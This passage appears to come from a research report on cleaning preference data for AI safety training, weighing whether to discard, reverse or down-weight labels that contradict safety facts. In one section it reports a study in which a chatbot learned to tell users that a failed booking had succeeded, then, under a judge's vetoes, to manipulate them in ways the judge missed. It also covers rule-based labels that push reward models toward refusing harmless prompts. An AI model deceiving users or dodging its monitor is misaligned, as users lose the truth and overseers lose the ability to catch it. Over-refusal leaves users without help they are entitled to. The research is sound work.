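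Removing more pairs does not keep improving the result. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into more interpretable features, and found 32 features related to safety. They scored each pair by how much more strongly the chosen answer showed the safe features, and how much less strongly it showed the unsafe ones, than the rejected answer did. They then removed the lowest-scoring pairs, retrained the reward models, and tested them on the safety part of RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better answer higher.

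| Share of pairs removed | 1B model, lowest-scoring pairs | 1B model, random pairs | 3B model, lowest-scoring pairs | 3B model, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 92.30 | 94.86 | 94.86 |
| 2% | 93.06 | 92.57 | 95.41 | 94.59 |
| 4% | **94.20** | 92.97 | **96.46** | 94.32 |
| 6% | 93.33 | 92.03 | 95.56 | 94.73 |
| 8% | 93.38 | 92.84 | 95.95 | 94.73 |
| 10% | 93.42 | 91.22 | 95.76 | 94.05 |

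Both models' safety scores peaked at 4% removal, then fell by up to a point as more pairs were removed. Shi and colleagues suggest that heavier removal takes out rare boundary cases that help the reward model generalise. That fits the selection argument, but the scores aren't enough to confirm it. Random removal also shifted the smaller model's score by about a point. Another table in the paper gives lower scores for 8% removal, including 94.83 for the larger model, which would put it back at its starting level. The peak is suggestive, but it isn't strong enough evidence to recommend removing 4%.

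The method also differs from discarding contradicting labels because a low score can mean that both answers are unsafe or that neither has much to do with safety. Many of the roughly 4,000 pairs removed at the peak may therefore have had consistent labels.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that some labels have far more influence than others. Reversing the 0.5% of labels that most strongly favoured safety cut the smaller model's safety score from 92.30 to 83.11, while reversing ten times as many at random gave a score of 92.84. The average effect of deleting a pair can therefore be small even when a few pairs have a large effect.

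A developer can also remove unreliable raters instead of unwelcome labels. *Users as Annotators* (2025) simulated users who varied in how carefully they compared answers, estimated each user's attentiveness, and kept the most attentive 80%. DPO on the smaller dataset raised the win rate over the starting model by roughly 5% compared with DPO on the full dataset. Removing careless raters avoids the one-sided count because it removes their votes for both safe and unsafe answers, but it doesn't address attentive raters who share a false belief.

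### When a model vetoes harmful examples

All of these filters worked on a fixed dataset. In many real systems, the model being trained also produces the next round of examples, so it can learn to get past the filter.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the chatbot talked to users, and training reinforced the conversations they rated highest and discouraged those they rated lowest. The new version of the chatbot then produced the next round of conversations. The users gave better ratings for some kinds of harm, such as a therapy chatbot supporting their wish to take drugs or steal. The chatbot started out well behaved and became harmful within a few rounds.

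The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training. They tried a plain question about harm, a longer list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a low cut-off. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

In one task, users asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool always returned an error that they couldn't see. Without vetoes, the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. With vetoes, it stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by casting doubt on the weather at their destination. This was harder to detect, and the judge missed much of it even though it could see the failed tool call and had been instructed that hiding an error from the user was deception.

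In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that had passed. Williams and colleagues were surprised that the vetoes achieved so little, since the judge had discarded a large share of the conversations in most settings.

These ratings came from simulated users, some with deliberately unrealistic tastes, and covered whole conversations, so the result doesn't show how often filters would fail on ordinary comparisons. The same mechanism should also apply there, though. If raters reward something harmful and the filter catches only its obvious forms, training can still reinforce the subtle ones. A developer who collects fresh comparisons in rounds, as Meta did for Llama 2, should check what has replaced the behaviour the filter removed.

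### Health economists and "irrational" answers

Health economists have argued for two decades about deleting survey responses. They run discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people choose between hypothetical treatments or services that differ in features such as risk, waiting time and cost. The usual statistical model for choices between two options has the same form as Bradley-Terry, with utilities in place of scores. Many of these surveys include a dominance test, a question in which one option is better in every respect. Some people choose the worse option, and researchers must decide whether to keep their answers.

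The case for deletion is that inattentive or inconsistent people can make estimates imprecise or biased, as Özdemir, Mohamed and colleagues (2010) note in *Who pays attention in stated‐choice surveys?*. They add that most studies of the problem had dropped such people. Some answers are also very hard to defend. *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets*, a study of how people in England value health states, excluded 84 respondents and kept 912. Of those excluded, 23 had given all ten states the same value, and 61 had valued the worst possible state no lower than the mildest one they saw.

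In the best-known case against deletion, *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, Lancsar and Louviere (2006) argued that it can remove valid preferences, bias the sample and reduce the study's statistical power. They also argued that an answer may look irrational only because the researcher doesn't know the reason for it, and that the statistical model already allows for some unexpected choices.

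Random utility theory treats utility as the sum of an explained part and a random part. Lancsar and Louviere's *Conducting Discrete Choice Experiments to Inform Healthcare Decision Making* explains that the random part can cover features the researcher left out, differences between people, and measurement error. The fitted coefficients shrink as the random part grows. Deleting surprising answers makes people look more decisive than they were and inflates the coefficients, as in the bleach example, where the gap rose from 0.85 to 4.95.

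The model predicts how many people should fail a dominance test. If the better option leads by 2.2 points, about 10% should choose the other one. *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues, 2018) compared such predictions with the observed failures. Fewer people failed than the model predicted in half of the 14 choice sets analysed, and significantly more failed in only two. Likewise, a handful of contradicting labels on a topic doesn't indicate that anything is wrong with the raters.

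Interviews and follow-up questions show that the failures are a mixture:

- In *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?*, 8 of 274 people chose the worse option, and their explanations suggested carelessness. One person picked the more expensive programme and gave the reason "costs less".
- MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues, in *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, found that 34 of 201 people failed at least one test of this general kind. Between 38% and 42% gave reasons other than inattention or a mental shortcut.
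- Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009), in *Rationalising the ‘irrational’*, had people think aloud as they answered. Tervonen and colleagues cite this work for the point that people add information of their own, such as assuming that expensive care must be better.
- Healthcare Economist's *Respondent selection of dominated choices in discrete choice experiments* (2026) describes a survey in which 54% of people chose a medical device that carried risks and had no benefit. When researchers spelled this out to 170 of them, 121 chose a device again.

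Slips can't explain the last result, because most people repeated their choice after a correction. But it is also hard to see what valid preference a useless and risky device could satisfy. Perhaps these people didn't believe that anyone would offer a device with no benefit.

Discarding labels also changes whose preferences count. Özdemir and colleagues found that white, higher-income and better-educated women were less likely to fail consistency tests, so dropping everyone who fails tilts the sample towards these women. The tests are also poor at finding unreliable people. In *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, Jonker, Roudijk and Maas found that in all but one scenario, dominance tests and repeated questions did considerably worse than a statistical check of how well a person's choices fit the model as a whole.

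The dispute may matter little in practice. Tervonen and colleagues found that 46% of the studies with a dominance test had excluded people because of it. In the ten studies where the model was fitted both with and without those people, the results barely changed. This is reassuring for surveys where failures are rare and every question helps estimate the same few coefficients, but it is weaker evidence for language models, because a few dozen pairs may be all the direct training a model gets on one hazard.

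Health economists also want to know what people prefer, whereas developers who train a safety model want to know which answers are dangerous. Deleting a sincere answer makes the economist's estimate worse, but a vote for the bleach tip is poor evidence about danger, however sincere it is. Lancsar and Louviere's objection therefore applies mainly to models of what raters like. It is especially strong there because the bleach comparison isn't a true dominance test. The dangerous tip is better written, and a rater who prefers it for that reason has judged the prose correctly.

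Under the DIRECT checklist for reporting discrete choice experiments in health, researchers should state whether they removed any respondents and why. A developer could similarly publish the number of discarded labels by topic and rule, then train once with them and once without. The comparison should include test pairs with well-hidden dangers, since discarding labels is most likely to have removed many of these from the training data.

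## When does relabelling work better than discarding?

Relabelling works better than discarding when a reversed label is very likely to be right and the topic would otherwise have few correct labels. Both conditions hold for a hazard that most raters misunderstand. But in a typical dataset, contradicting labels are so rare that most of a checker's flags are wrong, so reversing the flagged labels adds errors. In the broadest experimental comparison, removing suspect pairs usually produced a better model than reversing them. Results from several other experiments favour reversal, but most of those experiments didn't compare it with removing the same pairs.

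### Three ways to change a label

In one HH-RLHF comparison, a user who has had a few drinks asks whether it is all right to drive. One answer suggests trying to drive first, as a test. The other advises against driving if the user feels drunk, and suggests a bus or an Uber. The rater preferred the first answer. Song, Watson and colleagues found this label in an audit of the dataset in *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026).

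When a label contradicts a known safety fact, a developer can correct it with a rule that swaps the chosen and rejected answers whenever the checker marks the chosen one unsafe and the rejected one safe. This takes almost no effort, but every mistake by the checker becomes a wrong label. An expert can instead read both answers and decide, which is more accurate but much slower. The developer can also show the rater the relevant fact, such as that alcohol impairs driving before people feel drunk, and ask the same question again. The new label is still a rater's preference, whereas the other two methods replace that preference with the checker's result or the expert's decision.

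In the bleach example, reversal by rule turns both cases into 1,000 votes for the safe answer. With the lighter penalty used earlier (λ = 1), the safe answer then leads by 5.2 points. After discarding, it leads by 5.0 points in case A and 4.5 in case B. The two treatments differ more when the checker is wrong. If the checker marks the explanation of the toxic gas as unsafe, discarding leaves 100 votes for the refusal, which then leads by 3.4 points. Reversal gives the refusal all 1,000 votes and a lead of 5.2 points.

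In return, reversal keeps the hard cases, including the 60 comparisons with a hidden danger that discarding removed in the earlier example.

### When reversing reduces errors

Let R be the number of right flags, W the number of wrong flags, and M the number of contradicting labels that the checker misses. The number of wrong labels in the training data is then:

- R + M if the developer keeps every label
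- W + M if the developer reverses every flagged label
- M if the developer discards every flagged label

Reversing reduces errors only if W is smaller than R, so more than half of the flags must be right. The table applies this to a dataset of 10,000 comparisons and the earlier checker, which catches 90% of contradicting labels and wrongly flags 3% of the others. The last two rows add an equally accurate reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the checker's.

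| Treatment | Wrong labels if 2% contradict | Wrong labels if 10% contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 200 | 1,000 |
| Reverse every flag | 314 | 370 |
| Discard every flag | 20 | 100 |
| Reverse confirmed flags, restore the rest | 47 | 198 |
| Reverse confirmed flags, discard the rest | 29 | 108 |

Automatic reversal makes the data worse at the 2% rate but removes most of the errors at 10%. Discarding always leaves the fewest errors, so relabelling can never do better on a simple error count.

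The share of wrong labels can. Discarding shrinks the dataset, so the contradicting labels that the checker missed make up more of what is left. Reversal produces a lower share of wrong labels than discarding when

W / (R + W) < M / (number of unflagged labels)

Reversing flagged labels leaves a smaller share of wrong labels than discarding them only if the reversed labels are more reliable than the ones the checker left alone. In the dataset where 10% of labels contradict a safety fact, 23% of the reversed labels would be wrong, compared with about 1% of the unflagged ones, so discarding is better. Reversing is better for the 50 pairs about mixing cleaning products, where the checker flags 27 of the 30 contradicting labels and fewer than one of the other 20. Discarding leaves about 22 labels, of which 3, or 13%, are wrong. Reversing leaves all 50, of which about 4, or 7%, are wrong, and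 so also gives the model more than twice as many examples of the hazard.

The choice is less clear between these extremes. If reversed labels are right 77% of the time, they still push the model in the right direction on average, but their value depends on how much other data covers the same topic.

### PrefCleanBench

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They used four datasets: HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback (for which GPT-4 scored answers from 17 models) and HelpSteer2 (for which several people rated each answer). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each cleaned dataset, first to imitate the chosen answers and then with DPO. A separate reward model scored the results.

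Three of the 13 methods only remove pairs, based on features such as how complex the prompt is. The other ten come from five ways of flagging a suspect pair, each with one version that removes the pair and one that reverses it. In each table cell, the first number is the average reward after removal and the second is the average after reversal.

| How the pairs were flagged | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
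|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o preferred the rejected answer | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Low score gap in eight reward models trained on the same data | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| All six outside reward models preferred the rejected answer | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
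| Most of the six preferred the rejected answer | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
| A measure of how much the prompt helps predict each answer | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |

Removal scored higher than reversal in 16 of the 20 matched comparisons. It beat no cleaning in 13 of the 20, while reversal beat it in only 3. When GPT-4o compared the new models' answers with those of the uncleaned model, removal did better than reversal in 14 comparisons, worse in 5 and the same in 1.

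The gap between discarding and relabelling was widest on PKU-SafeRLHF. Removing the pairs whose labels were contradicted by most of the outside reward models raised the average reward from 6.32 to 8.48, while reversing those labels lowered it to 3.18. The three results ranked in the same order under two other reward models.

Yeh and Li explain that reversal repairs only labels that point the wrong way. Removal also deals with bad prompts and with pairs in which both answers make harmful suggestions. The safety marks from Kumar and colleagues suggest that such pairs are common in PKU-SafeRLHF. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged, and found that many had prompts that gave the model little to work with, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Some of the flagged labels were also correct, so reversing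 them introduced errors that removal would have avoided.

They also noticed why a committee may do better than a single judge. When both answers were harmful, GPT-4o still had to score one above the other, and it agreed with the recorded label about half the time, which kept the pair in the data. Six reward models tended to disagree with each other, so the pair was more likely to be removed.

The exceptions partly fit the error arithmetic. On HH-RLHF, reversing labels worked better than removing them when all six outside models disagreed with the label, which is when it is most likely to be wrong. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, even removing the pairs that all six models disputed halved the reward, to 3.27, while removing the larger set disputed by a majority, which includes all of those pairs, raised it by a third. Label accuracy alone can't explain that difference. The published scores also have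 no error bars, so the pattern across all 20 comparisons is better evidence than the size of any one gap.

The training procedure may also have made reversal look worse than it would elsewhere. Because each model first learned to imitate the chosen answers, a wrongly reversed pair taught it to write the worse answer as well as to prefer it. A developer who trains only a reward model would avoid teaching a model to write the worse answer in this way. Yeh and Li tested reversal only with DPO on the one Llama model, although they tried majority-vote removal with seven other training algorithms and four other base models, and it usually helped. They also looked for low quality in general, and contradicting a safety fact is only one kind of low quality.

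### Experiments that favour reversal

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged how much higher they scored the chosen answer than the rejected one in each pair. For about a quarter of the pairs the average was negative, meaning that the models scored the rejected answer higher even though they had been trained on the opposite label. New reward models trained only on the lowest-scoring pairs did worse than guessing. Reversing the labels made those same pairs useful for training.

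Their check with GPT-4 suggests why. They sorted held-out comparisons by the same measure and looked at how often GPT-4 agreed with the original label:

| Group of 500 pairs | GPT-4 agreed with the label |
|---|---|
| Strongest support from the reward models | 95.6% |
| Score gap near zero | 54.4% |
| Strongest disagreement from the reward models | 16.4% |

If GPT-4's judgments were correct, reversing the most disputed labels would fix about five for every one it made wrong, but reversing labels with scores near zero would introduce slightly more errors than it fixed. A developer who reverses labels therefore needs to stop well before the checker's scores reach zero.

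*RLTHF* used the same method to correct its two datasets. On HH-RLHF, DPO on the corrected labels beat the starting model 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the original labels. On the summaries, the figures were 60.2% and 59.4%. Neither this experiment nor the one by Wang and colleagues tested removing the disputed pairs, so they show that reversing labels can work better than leaving them unchanged, but not whether it works better than discarding them.

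PrefCleanBench included that comparison, using a flagging method adapted from Wang and colleagues. On HH-RLHF, reversing the flagged labels scored 5.25, below both removing them (6.33) and no cleaning (6.00). The scoring and training differed, so this isn't a strict replication. But on the same dataset, reversing the labels that most of the outside reward models disagreed with raised the score to 7.01. Reward models trained on the suspect labels have learned some of their errors, which may make them unreliable for choosing which labels to reverse.

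*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment in favour of reversal. The team gathered 40 million comparisons from public sources, discarded 14 million and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the remaining 26 million. The model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. When they reversed the labels on the discarded comparisons and added them to the training data, the average rose to 88.6, with gains on all seven benchmarks. On a test of picking the most harmless answer from several, the score rose from 82.8 to 86.6.

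The model trained with the reversed pairs also had more training data, which could account for some of the gain. Quantity alone probably doesn't explain it, because adding 12 million uncurated pairs in an earlier version of the project didn't improve on the starting model. But adding more curated pairs did help. A fair test would compare the reversed pairs with an equal number of new pairs labelled correctly from the start, and Liu and colleagues don't report one.

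The selection was also unusually careful. One of the reward models that screened the data was trained only on human-verified comparisons, and language models that helped judge the pairs were first given similar human-verified examples. A label reversed here was therefore much more likely to be right than one reversed by an ordinary checker. The result supports the condition derived above, that reversing labels works better than discarding them when the flags are very accurate.

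### Letting written rules decide

In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) replaced all the raters' choices with labels based on safety rules. They wrote a pool of 100 rules with the help of GPT-4. For each comparison, a small model selected five rules that were relevant to the prompt and on which the two answers were likely to differ most. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then scored both answers on those rules, and the answer with the higher average was labelled as preferred.

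They relabelled samples of HH-RLHF in this way and trained reward models on them, then trained others on the original human labels. The RewardBench scores below are averages of two runs. "Do Not Answer" contains questions a model should refuse, and the harmless prompts are ones that contain alarming words but that it should answer.

| Training pairs | Labels | Do Not Answer | Answering harmless prompts | Overall safety |
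|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Human | 76.1 | 95.8 | 92.4 |
| 1,000 | Rules | 85.7 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
| 2,000 | Human | 75.6 | 95.4 | 92.5 |
| 2,000 | Rules | 86.8 | 90.4 | 93.5 |
| 5,000 | Human | 72.8 | 94.0 | 91.2 |
| 5,000 | Rules | 90.1 | 89.6 | 93.7 |

With 5,000 pairs, the rule-based labels raised the reward model's Do Not Answer score from 72.8 to 90.1 and lowered its score on harmless prompts from 94.0 to 89.6. The model got about 24 more of the 136 dangerous questions right and about 11 more of the 250 harmless ones wrong. As the number of pairs grew, the rule-based labels moved the reward model steadily towards refusal, while the human labels made it worse at both tasks.

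The overall safety score went up because it counts both refusing and answering, weighted by the size of each test. Real traffic contains far more harmless prompts than dangerous ones, so the same trade-off could leave most users worse off. The pool contained only safety rules, so an answer gets little credit for being useful. The trade-off appeared again when Li and colleagues labelled other data with different sets of rules. Their own selection method had the best safety score, 95.1, and the lowest score on harmless prompts, 93.2.

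The rules decided every label, so the experiment doesn't isolate the contradicting ones, and it had no version that discarded pairs. It does show that when the same rules label a whole dataset, their errors all go in the same direction, so more data makes the resulting bias stronger.

### Repairing HH-RLHF

Song and colleagues compared deleting labels with reversing them in the audit that found the drink-driving label. Their method approximates the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member of a group contributes to a joint result. They showed a language model one comparison as an example and measured how this changed the probability the model gave to the recorded label of a similar comparison. This helps identify labels that fit badly with those of similar comparisons.

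Song and colleagues flagged 8,500 of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and had Gemini 3.1 Pro read each one beside the neighbour it conflicted with most. Gemini rated the flagged label as wrong 32.4% of the time, compared with 14.9% for labels drawn at random. The flags were therefore informative, but most were wrong, and reversing every flagged label would have added errors. Song and colleagues reversed only the labels for which Gemini had confirmed that the rejected response was better.

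They trained the same 9-billion-parameter model with DPO on four versions of the data. They measured how often each resulting model favoured the answer marked as better, on the full test set and on 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had corrected.

| Training data | Change | All test pairs | Corrected test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | None | 68.45% | 69.01% |
| Sanitised | Deleted 3,830 confirmed errors | 68.76% | 71.83% |
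| Metric-only | Deleted 8,344 flagged pairs without asking Gemini | 68.79% | 72.54% |
| Repaired, first run | Reversed 2,890 labels and deleted 974 pairs | 68.55% | 72.54% |
| Repaired, second run | Same as the first run | 68.96% | 70.42% |

The audit found no dependable difference between reversing and deleting. The paper's main comparison uses the second repaired run, which scored highest on the full test set, but the sanitised model was trained with an earlier version of the software. The first repaired run used that version and scored slightly lower than the sanitised model, 68.55% against 68.76%, though it scored higher on the corrected pairs by a single pair. The two repaired runs differ from each other by more than either differs from the sanitised one.

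One reason may be that most of these labels had little influence on the model. When Song and colleagues trained on the uncleaned data, the model favoured the recorded choice in only 41% of the confirmed errors, compared with 71% of clean pairs. Similar comparisons with correct labels had already outweighed the errors, so reversing the wrong labels taught the model little it hadn't already learned. Reversal should matter more when similar comparisons are also mislabelled, as in case B of the bleach example. This audit is poorly suited to finding such labels, because a mistake that most raters share doesn't stand out from the labels on similar comparisons.

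Reversal had one practical advantage: it could correct labels without removing rare topics from the data. Song and colleagues exempted about 2,400 pairs with unusual prompts from deletion to preserve those topics, but still reversed 34 labels in that group.

Whether relabelling works better depends on the judge, and the judges often disagreed. Song and colleagues gave 448 flagged test pairs to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, which found errors in 38.4%, 35.0% and 25.2% of them. Any two models agreed on 60% to 68% of the test pairs, and all three agreed on 48%. If the models had given verdicts at random at those same rates, any two would have agreed on 53% to 57%, and all three on 33%. Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in how strict the models are about calling a label wrong, and the cases were difficult by design. Even so, a developer who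 reversed labels based on one model's verdicts would have produced a noticeably different dataset with another model.

### Asking an expert, or asking the rater again

Requiring a second opinion makes reversal much safer. In the error table, adding a reviewer at the 2% rate cut wrong labels after reversal from 314 to 47, or to 29 if the developer discarded the flags that the reviewer rejected.

*RLTHF* is designed to reduce the amount of labelling experts must do. It automatically reverses the labels that conflict most with its reward model's scores and sends people the next most doubtful ones. With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, chosen in this way, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. The resulting language model beat the starting model 58.1% of the time, compared with 52.5% when people labelled the same number of randomly chosen pairs. However, the "human" labels were simulated, using a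 version of the dataset that another reward model had corrected. The experiment therefore measures how well the method finds disputed labels but doesn't test how well real experts would resolve them.

Evidence on helping raters is more limited. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators check three similar sets of comparisons with increasing amounts of help, then trained a reward model on each set. The starting model averaged 71.0 on their benchmarks.

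| What the annotators had | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also, model-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also, a full protocol with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

The protocol required annotators to use a search engine when a task involved checking facts, and left the final judgement to them. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain without help could be due to chance, but the 3.2-point gain with the full protocol is much too large for that. In a related test, simple filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, while filtering by people put the reward model 2.3 points above its starting level.

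This suggests that raters who can look things up give better labels, but it doesn't separate the effect of searching from that of the AI assistants, and it covers preferences of all kinds. It also doesn't test asking raters again, since nobody saw the same pair before and after learning a fact. Asking again may not correct a label, since in the survey about medical devices, most people who had chosen a useless and risky device chose one again after researchers explained the problem.

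When asking raters again works, it gives the model better-calibrated evidence than reversing their votes by rule. Suppose a developer tells the 600 raters who preferred the bleach tip in case B that the mixture releases toxic gas, and 480 of them change their minds. The safe answer then has 880 votes and the dangerous one 120, a lead of ln(880/120) = 2.0 points. This finite gap reflects what informed people prefer. Reversing all 600 votes would make the result unanimous, so the size of the gap would depend on the training settings. The 120 who still prefer the dangerous tip may be judging the prose, or may not believe the warning, and the developer could find out which by briefly asking for their reasons.

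Raters who are asked to relabel should see the fact and its source but not the checker's verdict, because people tend to agree with a verdict they are shown. The developer should also ask some of the raters who chose the safe answer to relabel. If only those who chose the dangerous answer are asked, every changed label will agree with the checker's verdict, even when the rater changed it by mistake.

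### When both answers are unsafe

None of these methods can fix a pair by relabelling it if both answers are unsafe. In the earlier example, one answer recommends mixing bleach and ammonia outdoors and the other recommends doing it in a closed bathroom. Neither order helps, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. The pair therefore provides no information about whether either answer should score above or below a safe cleaning tip. The same is true of DPO, which compares how far the probabilities of the two unsafe answers have moved from those under the reference model.

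When a comparison offers two dangerous recipes, one for use outdoors and one for a closed bathroom, an expert can write a safe tip or correct one drafted by a model. The developer can then add two comparisons in which the safe tip beats each recipe. The original label can stay, since it correctly records that the outdoor recipe is less dangerous. Together, the three comparisons correctly rank the safe tip first, the outdoor recipe second and the closed-bathroom recipe last.

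Writing a new answer can also work better than reversing the label when the only safe answer in the pair is a curt refusal. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products work well together, and the rater prefers an answer that recommends mixing bleach and ammonia to one that just declines. Reversing the label teaches the model to decline an ordinary household question. A new answer that names safe products and warns about the dangerous mixture can be marked as better than both, so the model learns to avoid recommending the mixture without learning to refuse. The new answer should be similar to the others in length and tone, or the reward model may learn to score answers by the expert's style rather than by whether the chemistry is safe.

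## Can the labels be given less weight instead?

Giving contradicting labels less weight can put the safe answer ahead without deleting any votes, but the developer has to decide which labels to doubt and by how much. The standard corrections for noisy labels don't require that decision because they apply one flip rate to the whole dataset. However, they assume that most labels on every topic are right, so they reinforce any mistake that most raters share. Newer methods estimate how likely each label is to be wrong and have done well against artificial errors, but those errors were easier to correct than a widespread false belief about bleach.

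### What an error depends on

*Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey of research on training with wrong labels, classifies errors by what makes them more likely:

- Uniform noise has the same chance of affecting every item. A rater who occasionally clicks the wrong button produces it.
- Class-dependent noise depends on what the correct label is. Raters who lean towards whichever answer appears first will err more often when the second answer is better.
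- Instance-dependent noise depends on the content of the item. Raters who are swayed by fluent prose will err mostly when the worse answer is the better written one.

When labels contradict safety facts because of ignorance, persuasive writing or dislike of refusals, the errors are instance-dependent, meaning they depend on an item's features. The survey noted in 2020 that researchers had studied this kind of error least because it is hard to model. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) adds that many papers test their methods by flipping a random share of labels, and far fewer simulate instance-dependent errors.

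Random flips are popular partly because they have an exact remedy. In 2013 Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to adjust any loss so that random flips cancel out on average, even when the flip rate depends on the class. With a single flip rate ε, the adjustment is

corrected loss = [ (1 − ε) × loss(label as recorded) − ε × loss(label reversed) ] / (1 − 2ε)

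With the coefficients given earlier for a 10% flip rate, 1.125 and −0.125, the corrected loss averages to L, the loss on the correct label. The corrected loss is 1.125L − 0.125L′ when the recorded label is correct and 1.125L′ − 0.125L when it is flipped, where L′ is the loss on the reverse of the correct label. Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 cancels the L′ terms and leaves exactly L.

### Conservative and robust DPO

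Robust DPO, from Chowdhury and colleagues, applies this correction to the DPO loss. Conservative DPO, also known as label smoothing, is simpler:

conservative loss = (1 − ε) × loss(label as recorded) + ε × loss(label reversed)

Conservative DPO gives no label more than 1 − ε confidence, and trains the model towards that probability. Robust DPO assumes that labels are flipped at random, at a known rate below one half. In practice developers don't know the rate, so they try several.

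With a flip rate of 10%, the bleach example gives these leads for the safe answer:

| Loss | Case A (30% contradicting labels) | Case B (60% contradicting labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | −0.41 |
| Conservative | 0.66 | −0.32 |
| Robust | 1.10 | −0.51 |

In case A, the conservative loss treats the 700–300 vote as 660–340. The robust loss treats it as 750–250, because a true 750 would shrink to 700 if 10% of all votes flipped at random. In case B, the robust loss wrongly treats some of the 400 votes for the safe answer as flips, which widens the dangerous tip's lead from 600–400 to 625–375.

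A flip rate below one half cannot change which answer is ahead. Conservative DPO narrows that answer's lead, and robust DPO widens it. Both methods therefore depend on the majority being right. A flip rate above one half would correct case B, but it would also reverse the labels on every other topic.

Robust DPO depends on that majority because it strengthens the push from every label. At a 10% flip rate, it makes each push 0.125 stronger than in ordinary DPO, on a scale where the largest ordinary push is 1, while the conservative loss makes each push 0.1 weaker. Robust DPO can't tell which labels are flipped, so it also pushes harder in the wrong direction on those. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the gains still outweigh the harm on average because flipped labels are the minority. Robust DPO also needs more data by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate, which is 1.6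 times as much at 10% and 25 times as much at 40%.

Both methods also affect topics where the labels are nearly perfect. If all 1,000 raters chose the safe tip, conservative DPO would still stop at a lead of 2.2 points. With robust DPO, the corrected count for the dangerous tip falls below zero when that tip gets fewer than 10% of the votes. No finite lead then minimises the loss, just as after discarding.

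The robust correction works well when the flips are random. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped. On a sentiment score from 0 to 1, robust DPO reached 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF without adding flips, assuming that 10% of the labels were already flipped. Robust DPO improved the model's win rate over its starting point by 51%, ordinary DPO by 46% and conservative DPO by 39%. Those win rates measure general quality, so they don't show what happened on topics where raters were mostly wrong.

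### Less weight for the contradicting labels only

A developer with a checker can leave the other labels alone and multiply the loss on each contradicting label by a weight w. The lead of the safe answer becomes

ln[ S / (w × D) ] = lead with every label at full weight + ln(1/w)

The weight thus adds a fixed number of points to whatever the raters said. A weight of 0.2 adds 1.61. The last column of the table applies the same weights to the pupil's question about why bleach and ammonia make a toxic gas, where 900 of 1,000 raters prefer the explanation and the checker wrongly marks it as unsafe.

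| Weight | Case A: lead of the safe tip | Case B: lead of the safe tip | Checker wrong: lead of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | −0.41 | 2.20 |
| 0.8 | 1.07 | −0.18 | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.54 | 0.29 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 2.46 | 1.20 | 0.59 |
| 0.05 | 3.84 | 2.59 | −0.80 |

In case B, which answer wins depends on the weight. The dangerous tip is still ahead at 0.8, but the safe one is ahead at 0.5. The votes are the same in both rows, so the developer can't tell from them which weight is right.

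A weight is easier to choose when treated as a voting rule. At a weight of 0.2, an answer that the checker flags as unsafe can win only if raters prefer it by more than five to one, or 83% of the votes. The dangerous tip in case B is well below that threshold, while the explanation wins with 90%. Discarding the labels would have put the refusal 3.4 points ahead. Reducing their weight therefore lets an overwhelming majority overrule the checker, which suits rules that the developer only partly trusts. There is little reason to let any majority overrule the checker on a known chemical reaction.

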